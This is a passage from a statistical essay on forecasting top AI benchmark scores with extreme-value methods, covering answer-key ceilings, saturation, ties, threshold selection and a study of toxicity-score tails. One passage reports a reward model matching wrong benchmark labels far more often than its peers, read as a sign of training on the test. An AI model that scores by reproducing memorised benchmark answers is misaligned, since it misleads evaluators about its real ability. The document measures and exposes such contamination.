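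If the answer key is wrong for 4% of items, a model that answers everything correctly scores 96%. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, gives a similar practical limit of about 96% for ArabicMMLU, a test of school knowledge in Arabic. Items with wrong keys also make up a larger share of errors as scores rise. If a model misses all of these items, they account for 40% of its errors at a score of 90%, and 80% at a score of 95%.

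A model can exceed this limit by reproducing wrong answers in the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that one leading reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. This suggests that its developers had trained it on the benchmark or tuned it too closely to it. On a test with 4% wrong keys, a model that is perfect on the sound items would score 99.1% at the higher rate of agreement and 97.5% at the lower. A score above the ceiling may therefore indicate contamination.

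Recent audits find errors in new and difficult benchmarks as well as old ones:

- *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The accuracy of eight leading models rose by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the items that had been faulty.
- The audit in *Jais 3* removed 5.3% of 69,168 items from Arabic benchmarks. The share ranged from 0.6% in a test of cultural knowledge to 18.2% in a medical one, and for about half of the removed items at least two AI judges blamed the answer key.
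- In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, a statistical screen of models' answers picked out suspicious items. Of those it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Many errors had come unchanged from older datasets.

These counts can be too low. The screening for *Jais 3* misses faults in any item that all the selected models answer correctly. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a more extreme case from image recognition. Its AI judges missed almost all the label errors that a human annotator found in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. As a result, accepting the judges' corrected labels raised the best model's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

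A lower ceiling also undoes the effect of the logit. If scores cannot exceed 96%, their logits cannot exceed $\log(0.96/0.04) = 3.18$. The logit is almost linear in the score near that point, so the limiting shape on the logit scale is again $-1/\alpha$ instead of 0. For a ceiling $B$, the transformation $\log\{x/(B-x)\}$ removes the endpoint, but it requires knowing $B$.

### Saturation and scores piled up at the top

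A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 language benchmarks. They divided the gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores by its standard error to get $R$, and defined a saturation index $e^{-R^2}$, which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated (0.7 or more), and 14 of those were very highly saturated (0.9 or more).

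The figure of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error. They use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, an unusual choice meant to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the top score on a 500-item test is 97% and the fifth is 95%. The index is 0.89 with the square root and 0.07 with all 500 items, so the test is classed as highly saturated in the first case and not very saturated in the second. When they switched to the full count, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking of benchmarks changed little. The index also doesn't measure the distance to the ceiling, since the top five models can be close together at 40%. For a tail forecast, the ranking is useful for choosing between benchmarks, but the distance to the ceiling has to be checked separately.

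Saturation is another reason a sample of announced scores can miss leading models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, or the mathematics test MATH-500. Several frontier models had already passed 90% on MMLU.

If a positive share $\varepsilon$ of models scores exactly $B$, the highest possible score, the limit theorem that justifies the generalised Pareto tail does not apply. Among models scoring above a threshold $u$, the share at $B$ is $\varepsilon/P(X>u)$, where $X$ is a model's score, and this share rises to 1 as $u$ approaches $B$. After any suitable rescaling, the excesses over $u$ therefore concentrate at a single value, which the theorem does not allow as a limit.

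To see what this does to a fit, add eight models with perfect scores to the 400 invented ones, whose other exceedances have shape −0.25. A simple estimate of the shape is $\tfrac12(1 - m^2/v)$, where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the excesses:

| Threshold | Other models above it | Share of exceedances at 100% | Estimated shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 40 | 17% | 0.00 |
| 84% | 16.4 | 33% | −0.17 |
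| 88% | 5.2 | 61% | −0.94 |

At the lowest threshold, the perfect scores look like the far end of a long tail, and the fit has no endpoint. At higher thresholds they dominate the remaining scores, and the estimated shape drops. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable, ends up at −1 because the generalised Pareto density falls to zero at the endpoint for shapes between −1 and 0, so it fits a cluster of scores there poorly. At −1 the density is flat. Below −1 it rises to infinity at the endpoint, so the likelihood has no maximum, and fitting programs usually stop at or near −1. Zhou, who sketches a proof of this drift towards −1, found a shape of −1.01 for one model's toxicity scores and −0.18 after a logit transform.

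### Ties

On a test with $N$ items, scores move in steps of $1/N$, so models tie, which a continuous distribution rules out. One remedy is the discrete generalised Pareto distribution. Count the excess in whole steps, and let $S$ be the probability under the ordinary generalised Pareto that an excess is larger than a given value. The probability of an excess of exactly $k$ steps is

$$P(K = k) = S(k) - S(k+1), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

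In *Discrete Extremes*, Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017) tested this on 500 simulated samples of 8,000 values each. They rounded the values down to whole numbers, fitted the roughly 700 at or above the threshold, and estimated the probability of an event that occurs once in 10,000 draws.

| Fit | Average shape (true value 0.5) | Average estimate of the probability | How often its 90% interval held the truth |
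| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrete | 0.49 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 86% |
| Continuous, data shifted by half a step | 0.37 | 0.4 in 10,000 | 20% |
| Continuous, no shift | 8.27 | 79 in 10,000 | 83% |

The last fit goes wrong because many tied values have an excess of exactly zero. Shrinking the continuous curve's scale towards zero gives these values an extremely high probability density, but the shape must then be extremely large to fit the other values. The fit's intervals usually contain the true value only because they are so wide. In a further test, on French words of 15 letters or more, the shifted continuous fit gave a shape of −0.04, which implies a maximum word length, and failed a goodness-of-fit test. The discrete fit gave a shape of +0.02 and passed.

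The simulated data were very coarse, with a typical excess of little more than one step. Hitz and colleagues show that the discrete and continuous fits agree when the scale parameter spans many steps. A scale parameter of 5 percentage points spans 25 steps on a 500-item test but only 1.5 on a 30-item test, so the correction matters mainly for short tests. Their theory covers only shape parameters of zero or more, which excludes the negative ones of raw percentages, although the formula can still be computed for these.

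An interval-censored fit is a close relative that works for any shape. It treats a recorded score $s$ as meaning "somewhere within half a step of $s$", and gives it the likelihood

$$G\!\left(s + \tfrac{1}{2N} - u\right) - G\!\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2N} - u\right),$$

where $G$ is the generalised Pareto distribution of the excesses. Varty, Tawn and colleagues (2021), in *Inference for extreme earthquake magnitudes accounting for a time-varying measurement process*, use this for Dutch earthquakes recorded to one decimal place. A value within half a step of the threshold could lie on either side of it, so they weight it by the probability that it lies above. With benchmark scores, it is easier to put the threshold midway between two possible scores, such as 80.1% on a 500-item test.

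In their simulations, using a lower threshold for the years with better sensors, which keeps more of the good data, cut the mean squared error of the parameter estimates by a factor of 9.6 compared with using one high threshold throughout. Every fit they compare allows for the rounding, so the simulations do not measure how much harm ignoring it would do. In the simulations of *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026), which concern positive shape parameters, rounding had little noticeable effect on the thresholds that automatic methods selected.

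Both remedies treat a score as the true score, rounded, but on most benchmarks sampling error is larger than rounding error. For a model with a true score of 95% on 500 items, the standard error is about 1 point, which is five times the 0.2-point step between possible scores. The two-layer model described earlier handles ties without further correction, because its data are whole numbers of correct answers. It also accounts for perfect scores by models whose true scores are below 100%. A model with a true score of 98% gets all of 50 items right 36% of the time, so models that all score 100% may have different true scores.

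### Ways around the ceiling

The logit scale is the easiest to try but needs the most care at the very top. The logit of 100% is infinite, so analysts usually add a small constant to the numbers of right and wrong answers, but the constant then determines the best model's position on the scale. On 500 items, a perfect score has a logit of 6.9 if the constant is 0.5 and 8.5 if it is 0.1. The scale is also noisy when a model makes few errors. Going from 51 wrong answers to 50 raises the logit by 0.02, whereas going from two to one raises it by about 0.7. The standard error grows from 0.15 at a true score of 90% to 0.45 at 99%, and this extra noise can lengthen the tail by itself. A logit fit to observed scores also assumes that the ceiling is 100%.

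Fixing the endpoint is more economical. If $B$ is known, the scale must equal $-\xi(B-u)$, and only one parameter remains. Its maximum likelihood estimate from $n$ exceedances $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^n \log\dfrac{B-u}{B-x_i}}, \qquad \hat\xi = -\frac{1}{\hat\alpha}.$$

With 40 exceedances and a true shape of −0.25, the standard error of the shape falls from about 0.12 to 0.04. The gain depends entirely on having the right $B$. The invented exceedances average 4 points above the threshold of 80%, and a tail with endpoint $B$ has a mean excess of $(B-u)/(\alpha+1)$. Matching that mean gives:

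| Assumed ceiling | $\alpha$ | Chance that at least one of the next 100 models passes 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 4 | 3.8% |
| 98% | 3.5 | 1.9% |
| 96% | 3 | 0.24% |

An error of a few points in the ceiling can therefore change the forecast by a factor of 16. It is best to estimate $B$ by auditing the items, and to repeat the forecast for every ceiling that remains plausible after the audit. The formula also fails if any score equals $B$, because the logarithm is then infinite. The two-layer model avoids this problem too.

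Another option is to treat a score at the ceiling as censored, recording only that the model's ability is at least as high as the test can measure. This makes sense for an ability that extends beyond the test, but not for the raw percentage, because a perfect score is exactly 100%. Censoring also makes the estimates less precise, especially when the shape is negative, because the largest values then carry much of the information. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *How long should a block be?*, cite an earlier calculation that censoring the top 1% of a generalised Pareto sample can halve the efficiency of the estimates. Janotti, Pedroso de Lima and Henriques-Rodrigues (2026), in *Intensity-Based Estimation of Extreme Value Models for Highly Censored Data*, warn that direct likelihood fitting can become numerically unstable under heavy censoring, with the shape especially sensitive. Their Bayesian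 alternative gave reliable uncertainty estimates in simulations, but they built it for survival times, and nobody seems to have tried it on benchmark scores.

A harder benchmark removes the pile-up of scores near the ceiling because the best models can still score differently on it. The forecast then applies to the new benchmark, and it carries over to the old one only if both measure the same ability. Linking successive versions of a test raises the same issue. Harder questions are also harder to check, as the corrections to Humanity's Last Exam show.

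### Putting many benchmarks on one ability scale

A latent ability scale combines easy and hard benchmarks, so that no single ceiling limits it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their model predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

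where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ (unrelated to the tail's $\alpha$) says how steeply scores rise with capability. Two models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared through others that connect them. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues fix them by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

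With a single benchmark, this capability is just the logit of the score. The latent scale therefore inherits the logit's assumption about spacing, and a different S-shaped curve would stretch the top of the scale differently. The latent scale also doesn't settle which tail shape is the real one. Ho and colleagues relate capability to a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Their fitted relation is $\exp(3.69\,C_m - 4.58)$. If capabilities had an exponential tail with a mean excess of 0.1 units, their tail shape would be 0, but that of the corresponding time horizons would be $3.69 \times 0.1 \approx 0.37$. A report could therefore accurately describe the same models as having a light tail in capability or a heavy tail in time horizon.

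The model also represents each AI system's capability with a single number. This works fairly well on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted, and several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. To forecast a score on one benchmark, the forecaster has to convert capability back into a percentage and add the spread of these errors. The formula also allows scores on every benchmark to rise to 100%, although Ho and colleagues acknowledge that faulty items keep the maximum lower on some.

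Few data determine the top of the scale. On a benchmark with slope 1, one percentage point corresponds to 0.04 units of capability when a model scores 50%, but to 0.34 units when it scores 97%. Easy benchmarks therefore provide almost no information about how far ahead the best model is, and its estimated position depends on the few hard benchmarks where its score is still in the middle range. The difficulty of these hard benchmarks is the least certain. Most models score close to zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think that their method probably overestimates the benchmarks' difficulty as a result. Such an error can carry over to the estimated capability of any model that does well on them.

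Psychometrics, the statistics of human testing, has long dealt with the same weakness. Federiakin (2025) applied psychometric methods to two versions of the Hugging Face leaderboard in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*. Each version ranked openly available models on six benchmarks. For the second version, which covered 1,543 models, the ability estimates had a reliability (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.58 when based on raw scores and 0.79 after a correction for guessing. Federiakin considers even the higher figure too low for high-stakes decisions.

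The linear approximation that Federiakin uses gives every model the same standard error, although abilities at the extremes are generally harder to measure because most items suit middling models. It therefore probably makes estimates for the best models look more precise than they are. The method also assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution and pulls each estimate towards the average, so a generalised Pareto tail fitted to these estimates would partly reflect that assumption. It is safer to estimate the tail and the abilities together, with the generalised Pareto replacing the normal distribution at the top, and then to repeat the fit, leaving out each of the hardest benchmarks in turn. If leaving out one benchmark moves the leading models by as much as a typical excess, there are too few hard items to support a forecast from that scale.

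## Setting the threshold and checking that the fit is stable

After choosing a population and a score scale, a forecaster must decide where the tail begins. The invented benchmark simply used a threshold of 80%. A lower threshold would keep more models but risks bias, because the generalised Pareto formula is a limit for high thresholds and scores nearer the middle may not follow it. A higher threshold makes the formula more accurate but increases the variance of the estimates, because fewer scores are left to fit it.

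To see the size of both effects, suppose scores follow a beta distribution with density proportional to $x^4(1-x)^3$. Its mean is 56%, its standard deviation is 16 points and its limiting shape is −0.25. The table gives the generalised Pareto tail that exactly matches the mean and variance of the excesses. This treats the forecaster as having unlimited data, so all of the fit's error is bias.

| Threshold | Expected models above it, out of 400 | Fitted shape | Fitted endpoint | Chance that at least one of the next 100 passes 95% |
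| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 162 | −0.50 | 92.3% | 0 |
| 70% | 78 | −0.40 | 95.8% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 23 | −0.33 | 98.2% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 2 | −0.28 | 99.6% | 3.7% |
| True distribution | | −0.25 (limit) | 100% | 3.6% |

The fit above 60% assigns zero probability to a score that is possible. The fit above 90% is nearly right, but two models are too few to estimate a tail. At 80% the bias is small, but with 23 models the standard error of the shape parameter is about 0.14. Changing the shape parameter by one standard error, with the mean excess held fixed, moves the forecast to 0 in one direction and 10% in the other.

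### Mean-excess plots

If the excesses over $u$ follow a generalised Pareto distribution with shape below 1, the average excess over any higher threshold $v$ is

$$e(v) = \frac{\sigma + \xi(v-u)}{1-\xi},$$

which is a straight line with slope $\xi/(1-\xi)$. The forecaster computes the average excess at each candidate threshold, plots the averages, and looks for the lowest threshold beyond which they lie on a line. A falling line indicates a tail with an upper limit, a level line an exponential tail, and a rising line a power law.

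If the tail has a shape of −0.25 and a scale of 5 points at 80%, the average excess over the threshold is 4.0 points at 80%, 3.2 at 84%, 2.4 at 88% and 1.6 at 92%. With 40 scores above 80%, the standard errors of these averages are about 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3 points. An exponential tail with the same average excess at 80% would give a level line at 4 points. At 88% the two lines are 1.6 points apart, less than two standard errors, so the mean excess plot would often fail to show whether the tail has an endpoint.

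Automating the mean-excess plot doesn't make it more reliable. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis*, Belzile and Davison's review of more than 40 selection procedures, applies several of them to 3,311 daily rainfall totals from Padua. The mean-excess plot seems to settle towards 50 mm. A published automatic version fits a weighted line above each candidate threshold and picks the threshold with the smallest error. It chose the lowest candidate, 13.6 mm, although its line passed below every point above 40 mm.

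### Parameter-stability plots

An exact generalised Pareto tail keeps the same shape when the threshold rises, so the forecaster can also fit the tail at a series of thresholds and plot each estimated shape with its confidence interval. The quantity $\sigma - \xi u$ should stay constant too. The usual rule is to choose the lowest threshold whose estimate is consistent with the estimates at all higher thresholds. Belzile and Davison tested an automatic version of this rule, which requires the estimates at all higher thresholds to lie inside the 95% interval at the chosen one.

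With few exceedances, the intervals are so wide that this rule accepts thresholds that are too low. Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2024), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, give an example with 1,000 simulated values whose tail is exactly generalised Pareto only above 1.0. Judging by the plot, any threshold above about 0.3 would be acceptable. They also plot a notoriously difficult dataset of 154 flood peaks on the River Nidd in Yorkshire. The estimated shape is about +0.5 (a very heavy tail) at low thresholds and about −0.5 (a short tail with an endpoint) at high ones.

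The estimates are also hard to compare by eye because they share data. The fit to the top 40 scores includes the 20 highest, so neighbouring estimates tend to move together, and a long level stretch may contain little independent evidence. The plot can also level off at a value other than the limiting shape, as it would for the normal distribution, whose limit is 0. With ten million simulated exceedances at each threshold, Belzile and Davison obtained shapes of −0.123 above the 90th percentile, −0.117 above the 95th and −0.088 above the 99th. These fits still followed the true tail closely for excesses with a probability as low as about 1 in 10,000.

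Another option is to model the bias and remove it. *Bias Reduced Peaks over Threshold Tail Estimation* (Beirlant, Maribe and colleagues, 2018) multiplies the generalised Pareto tail by a correction that fades as the threshold rises. The resulting estimates change less with the threshold, but the extra parameter makes them noisier. In an earlier version for power-law tails, the correction multiplies the variance by four under a common assumption about how fast the bias fades. With a few dozen exceedances, that increase in variance probably outweighs the gain in stability across thresholds.

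### Goodness-of-fit tests

A goodness-of-fit test directly checks whether the formula describes the excesses, which neither plot does. The Anderson–Darling test uses the fitted tail to convert each excess into the probability of a smaller one. If the fit is good, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test measures how far they depart from an even spread, giving extra weight to both ends. A small p-value means that a generalised Pareto tail would rarely produce so large a departure.

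A pass means little when there are few excesses. Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, simulated excesses from several distributions and counted how often the test rejected the generalised Pareto at the 5% level:

| True distribution of the excesses | 50 excesses | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamma | 47% | 65% | 95% | 100% |
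| Lognormal | 13% | 28% | 69% | 98% |
| Equal mix of tails with shapes −0.4 and +0.4 | 19% | 24% | 45% | 80% |
| Equal mix of tails with shapes −0.25 and +0.25 | 6% | 11% | 17% | 33% |
| Generalised Pareto with shape 0.25 | 7% | 5% | 7% | 6% |

The mixtures matter for benchmarks because top scores may come from two kinds of model with different tails. With 50 excesses, the test rejects the generalised Pareto fit no more often for the milder mixture than for data with a true generalised Pareto tail.

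Testing a series of thresholds creates a further problem. If the forecaster starts at the lowest threshold and stops at the first pass, a chance pass can end the search too early. Bader and colleagues adapt a rule called ForwardStop, which uses an average over the p-values so far. If $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are the p-values from the lowest threshold upwards, it rejects the first $\hat k$ thresholds, where

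$$\hat k = \max\Big\{k : -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log(1-p_i) \le 0.05\Big\}.$$

For example, if the p-values are 0.01, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.40, stopping at the first pass selects the second threshold. The running averages in the formula are 0.010, 0.036, 0.031 and 0.151, so ForwardStop rejects the first three thresholds and selects the fourth.

In a simulation where the correct choice was to reject the first 34 of 50 thresholds, ForwardStop rejected a median of 33, while stopping at the first pass rejected 29. ForwardStop can also reject every candidate, as it did for winter rainfall at 348 of 720 weather stations in the western United States, compared with 63 for the simpler rule. Bader and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they take it as a warning against fitting the tail at all.

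Belzile and Davison advise against ForwardStop because it led to lower thresholds in their simulations. Bader and colleagues probably got a different result because they compared the rule with a search upwards from the lowest threshold, whereas Belzile and Davison generally started from the highest. The theory behind ForwardStop does not resolve the disagreement, because it assumes independent p-values, which tests on overlapping samples do not produce.

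### Automated selection by matching quantiles

Murphy and colleagues propose a method that gives each candidate threshold a single number that accounts for both poor fit and small sample size.

1. Draw a new sample of the same size, with replacement, from the observed excesses.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto tail to the new sample.
3. Compare the fitted quantiles with the sample's own at 500 evenly spaced probabilities, and average the absolute differences.
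4. Repeat this 100 times and average the results.

The method selects the threshold with the smallest average. For the $b$-th new sample, with fitted parameters $\hat\sigma_b$ and $\hat\xi_b$ and sample quantiles $Q_b$, step 3 computes

$$d_b(u) = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{j=1}^{500}\left|\frac{\hat\sigma_b}{\hat\xi_b}\left[(1-p_j)^{-\hat\xi_b}-1\right]-Q_b(p_j)\right|.$$

The differences are large when the threshold is too low, because the formula fits badly, and they also tend to be large when it is too high, because small samples have erratic quantiles. They are measured in the units of the score, so the method may select different models as the tail on the raw scale than on the logit scale.

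In three of the main simulations, Murphy and colleagues joined two distributions at a sharp break. Their method found the break far more accurately than two leading rivals, and they attribute much of this success to the break itself. In a fourth case, the join was smooth and 279 of 1,000 values were in the true tail. The method's threshold error was then about the same as the better rival's (0.53 against 0.54), but it still extrapolated better. Its typical error in estimating the value that one draw in 100,000 exceeds was 3.0, against 4.5 and 5.6 for the rivals.

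Choosing a threshold from the data also adds uncertainty that most analyses leave out. To include it, Murphy and colleagues resample the whole dataset 200 times, select a new threshold each time, and simulate 200 further samples from each fitted tail. In the smooth case, 95% intervals calculated as if the threshold were known contained the true quantile only 79% to 83% of the time. The resampled intervals contained it 94% to 95% of the time and were about 50% to 60% wider. For normally distributed data, coverage rose from 51–75% to 76–87%, which is still too low because resampling cannot remove the bias present at every available threshold.

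### How the procedures compare

Belzile and Davison tested 18 procedures of these kinds on samples of 2,000 from 16 distributions. Each procedure selected a threshold between the 80th and 98th percentiles for estimating the value that one observation in a thousand exceeds. They compared the procedures with an "oracle", which uses the true value to pick the threshold that gives the best estimate. The oracle usually picked a threshold between the 87th and 90th percentiles. Most procedures picked the 80th, the lowest allowed, more often than any other.

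No procedure was best for every distribution. One by Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan was among the more reliable. It scores thresholds by how well their fits predict left-out observations, and can average over several thresholds instead of choosing one. A variant of the quantile-matching method that gives more weight to the highest values also did well, especially on heavy tails. The original quantile-matching method was competitive too. So was Wadsworth's test for a change in the behaviour of successive shape estimates, but it failed to return a threshold a third of the time. The differences were often small. On exact generalised Pareto data with shape −0.15, every procedure had a median error between 1.3 and 1.6 times the oracle's.

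The review also tests 21 procedures that mostly assume a positive shape parameter. These don't suit raw percentages, though a forecaster could use them on the odds scale. Many are sensitive to how many ordinary scores the analyst includes, and some fail badly on particular datasets.

Belzile and Davison then varied the conditions:

- Rounding affected the test of Bader and colleagues most, changing how often it selected the lowest threshold by around 57% on average. The software compares rounded data with simulated samples that are not rounded. Rounding the simulated samples as well would solve this, and anyone applying the test to benchmark scores should do so.
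- Serial correlation, in which each observation resembles the one before, hardly changed most choices of threshold. It did lead to estimates of extreme values that were much too high when the analysis ignored it.
- Sample size mattered little for the choice. Between 1,000 and 4,000 observations, most procedures changed how often they selected each percentile by only 1% to 2%. In theory, the tail should be a smaller share of a larger sample.

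These results apply only partly to benchmark forecasts, because the simulations measure errors in a quantile and a forecaster usually wants the probability of passing a given score. Near an endpoint, a small error in the quantile can mean a much larger error in that probability. In the beta example, one model in 2,690 exceeds a score of 95%, but the fit above 70% puts that score at 93.7%. The estimated quantile is 1.4% too low, while the forecast probability of passing 95% is too low by a factor of eleven.

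The smallest simulated samples had 1,000 observations, more than the number of models on most leaderboards. The River Nidd data are closer in size, with 154 observations. When Belzile and Davison applied 13 of the procedures to them, the number of exceedances ranged from 20 to 149. Murphy and colleagues report that their own method is stable on these data, keeping nearly all the observations whichever candidate thresholds they supplied, but Belzile and Davison found that it kept only 30 with a different set of candidates.

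### Zhou's five gates for language-model scores

The closest test of these checks on language models is Zhou's study of toxicity scores. Each of its samples contains one model's scores on many prompts, whereas a forecaster needs one benchmark score from each of many models. Zhou could therefore get more exceedances by running more prompts, but a forecaster has to wait for new models.

Four openly available models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each continued 30,000 text openings, and a classifier called Detoxify rated each continuation's toxicity between 0 and 1. Zhou asked whether two models could be equally toxic on average, and equally toxic in their worst tenth of answers, but have tails of different shapes. A comparison had to pass five gates, which Zhou set before the main runs:

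1. The 95% interval for the difference in mean toxicity lies within 0.10 of zero on the logit scale.
2. The interval for the difference in the average of the worst tenth lies within 0.20 of zero.
3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. The Anderson–Darling test does not reject either fit at the 5% level.
5. For both models, moving the threshold by two percentiles in either direction changes the shape by less than 0.05.

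After that, the two shapes counted as different only if their 95% intervals did not overlap and the estimates were more than 0.10 apart.

The sample size comes from a formula for the number of exceedances each model needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta\xi$ at the 5% level, it must be at least

$$n \ge \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1+\xi)^2}{(\Delta\xi)^2}.$$

For a shape near 0, the formula requires 393 exceedances in each group for a difference of 0.20 and 1,570 for a difference of 0.10. With 40 exceedances in each group and a shape of −0.25, the smallest difference that meets the bound is 0.47. Zhou's full rule is stricter than the formula. In simulations with about 1,500 exceedances, it detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials, but a difference of 0.10 in at most about 46%.

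The gates ruled out three results that might otherwise have been published. The first was a pilot difference of 0.28 between one model's shape parameters with and without added noise. The difference fell to 0.009 when the number of prompts was raised from 2,000 to 30,000. All the pilot samples had passed the Anderson–Darling test, but with 100 exceedances each, the standard error of such a difference is about 0.26.

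The second was an apparent heavy tail. On the raw scale at the 95th percentile, the four shapes ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, although no score can exceed 1, and the Anderson–Darling test rejected three of the fits. On the logit scale at the 99th percentile, the shapes ranged from −0.18 to 0.00 and all four fits passed. Some of this improvement may come from the higher threshold, because the test has less power with 300 exceedances than with 1,500. But for Mistral-Nemo, the largest model, the test at the 99th percentile rejected the fit to the raw scores (p = 0.002) and not the fit to the logits (p = 0.25), so the change of scale was enough by itself.

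The third appeared when Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds on the logit scale. One pair, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, met every condition except the stability gate, but it did so only at the 97th percentile, where the shapes differed by 0.139.

Zhou's final verdict uses the 99th percentile, where no pair passed, but the evidence for it is thin. Only the same pair had averages similar enough to pass the first two gates, and its shape parameters differed by 0.095, just below the required 0.10. Zhou acknowledges choosing the 99th percentile after seeing the results. That threshold also leaves 300 exceedances, fewer than the third gate requires, and the fifth gate cannot work there because it needs a threshold two percentiles higher. A second measure of the same texts, based on how low a probability another model assigned to them, failed the Anderson–Darling test for every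 model. The gates have therefore never let through a real difference on language-model data, and nobody knows how often they would block one.

### How much a stable estimate proves

The stability gate can be tested against theory. Suppose the tail is exactly generalised Pareto, so that the true shape doesn't change with the threshold. If $n_1$ models exceed the lower threshold and $n_2$ of them exceed the higher one, the shift between the two maximum likelihood estimates has a standard error of about

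$$(1+\xi)\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_2}-\frac{1}{n_1}}.$$

The minus sign is there because the two samples overlap. Wadsworth's test uses the same fact to separate real changes in shape from noise. For a shape near 0, the formula gives:

| Exceedances at the two thresholds | Standard error of the shift | Chance that the shift is below 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,500 and 900 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 900 and 300 | 0.05 | 71% |
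| 200 and 100 | 0.07 | 52% |
| 40 and 20 | 0.16 | 25% |

The first two rows describe the gate at Zhou's 97th percentile, where the neighbouring thresholds leave 1,500 and 300 exceedances. A model with an ideal tail passes both comparisons about 70% of the time, so two such models with independent errors both pass only about half the time.

Comparing the estimate with one at a lower threshold is also questionable. If the tail becomes generalised Pareto at the 97th percentile, the shape must be constant above that point but not below it, so the gate may reject the lowest valid threshold. For the third result, Zhou reports that Qwen's shape differed from both neighbouring values by more than 0.05, but the published estimates are +0.008 at the 97th percentile and −0.004 at the 99th. The rejection therefore seems to depend only on the comparison with the 95th percentile. The difference between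 Qwen and Llama may still be the most extreme chance result among 30 comparisons, but the gate doesn't show that it is.

The check is much weaker with a few dozen models. Suppose the best-fitting shape really changes by 0.2 between the threshold that leaves 40 models and the one that leaves 20. The two estimates would still differ by less than 0.05 about 11% of the time, compared with 25% for an ideal tail, whose shape stays the same. A flat plot is therefore only about twice as likely with an ideal tail as with a change this large. A shift in the plot is also weak evidence of a real change, because an ideal tail produces a shift of at least 0.2 about one time in five. Detecting a true change of 0.2 with 80% probability when the number of exceedances halves requires about 200 models above the lower threshold, and detecting a change of 0.1 requires about 800.

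A forecaster with 40 exceedances should therefore fix a rule for the threshold, such as the top tenth of scores if that leaves at least 20 exceedances, before looking at the fitted shapes. It is then useful to plot both the forecast and the shape against the threshold. In Padua, 14 procedures gave shapes from 0.07 to 0.24, but their estimates of once-in-a-century rainfall differed by only about 15%. If a benchmark forecast instead moves from 1% to 10% when the threshold changes by a few points, the forecaster should report that range or include the choice of threshold in the resampling.

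## Turning the fit into a forecast when top scores are few

Once the threshold is fixed, the forecast depends on estimates of the exceedance rate, the scale and the shape. With only a few dozen top scores, all three estimates are uncertain, and the forecast becomes less certain the further the target is above the best scores so far. The calculations below ignore dependence between related models and changes in the frontier over time.

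### From a fitted tail to a probability

Write $\zeta$ for the exceedance rate. The chance that one new model exceeds a score $x$ above the threshold $u$ is

$$p(x) = \zeta\left(1+\xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

or $\zeta e^{-(x-u)/\sigma}$ if the shape is zero. As before, the chance that at least one of $m$ new models exceeds $x$ is $1-(1-p(x))^m$.

Solving $m\,p(x)=1$ gives the score that one model in $m$ exceeds on average, which hydrologists call a return level:

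$$x_m = u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[(m\zeta)^{\xi}-1\right], \qquad\text{or}\quad x_m = u+\sigma\log(m\zeta)\ \text{ if } \xi=0.$$

When $m$ is large, the best of $m$ models has a 63% chance of beating the return level $x_m$, so the return level should not be mistaken for a prediction of the best score. The number of models above $x_m$ is zero with probability 37%, one with probability 37%, and two or more with probability 26%. Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan (2015) give these probabilities for long periods in *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty*, and they apply equally to large $m$.

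### Four hundred models on the logit scale

This example again has 400 models, a threshold of 80% and 40 exceedances, but the scores are in logits and the excesses average 0.40. The top scores are more spread out than in the earlier example, where this average would be about 0.30. The forecast for a score of 95% takes four steps.

1. The threshold has a logit of $\log 4 = 1.386$ and the target has a logit of $\log 19 = 2.944$, so a model needs an excess of 1.558.
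2. A generalised Pareto tail has a mean excess of $\sigma/(1-\xi)$. To keep the mean at 0.40, the scale must be $0.40(1-\xi)$, which is 0.48 for a shape of −0.2, 0.40 for 0 and 0.32 for +0.2.
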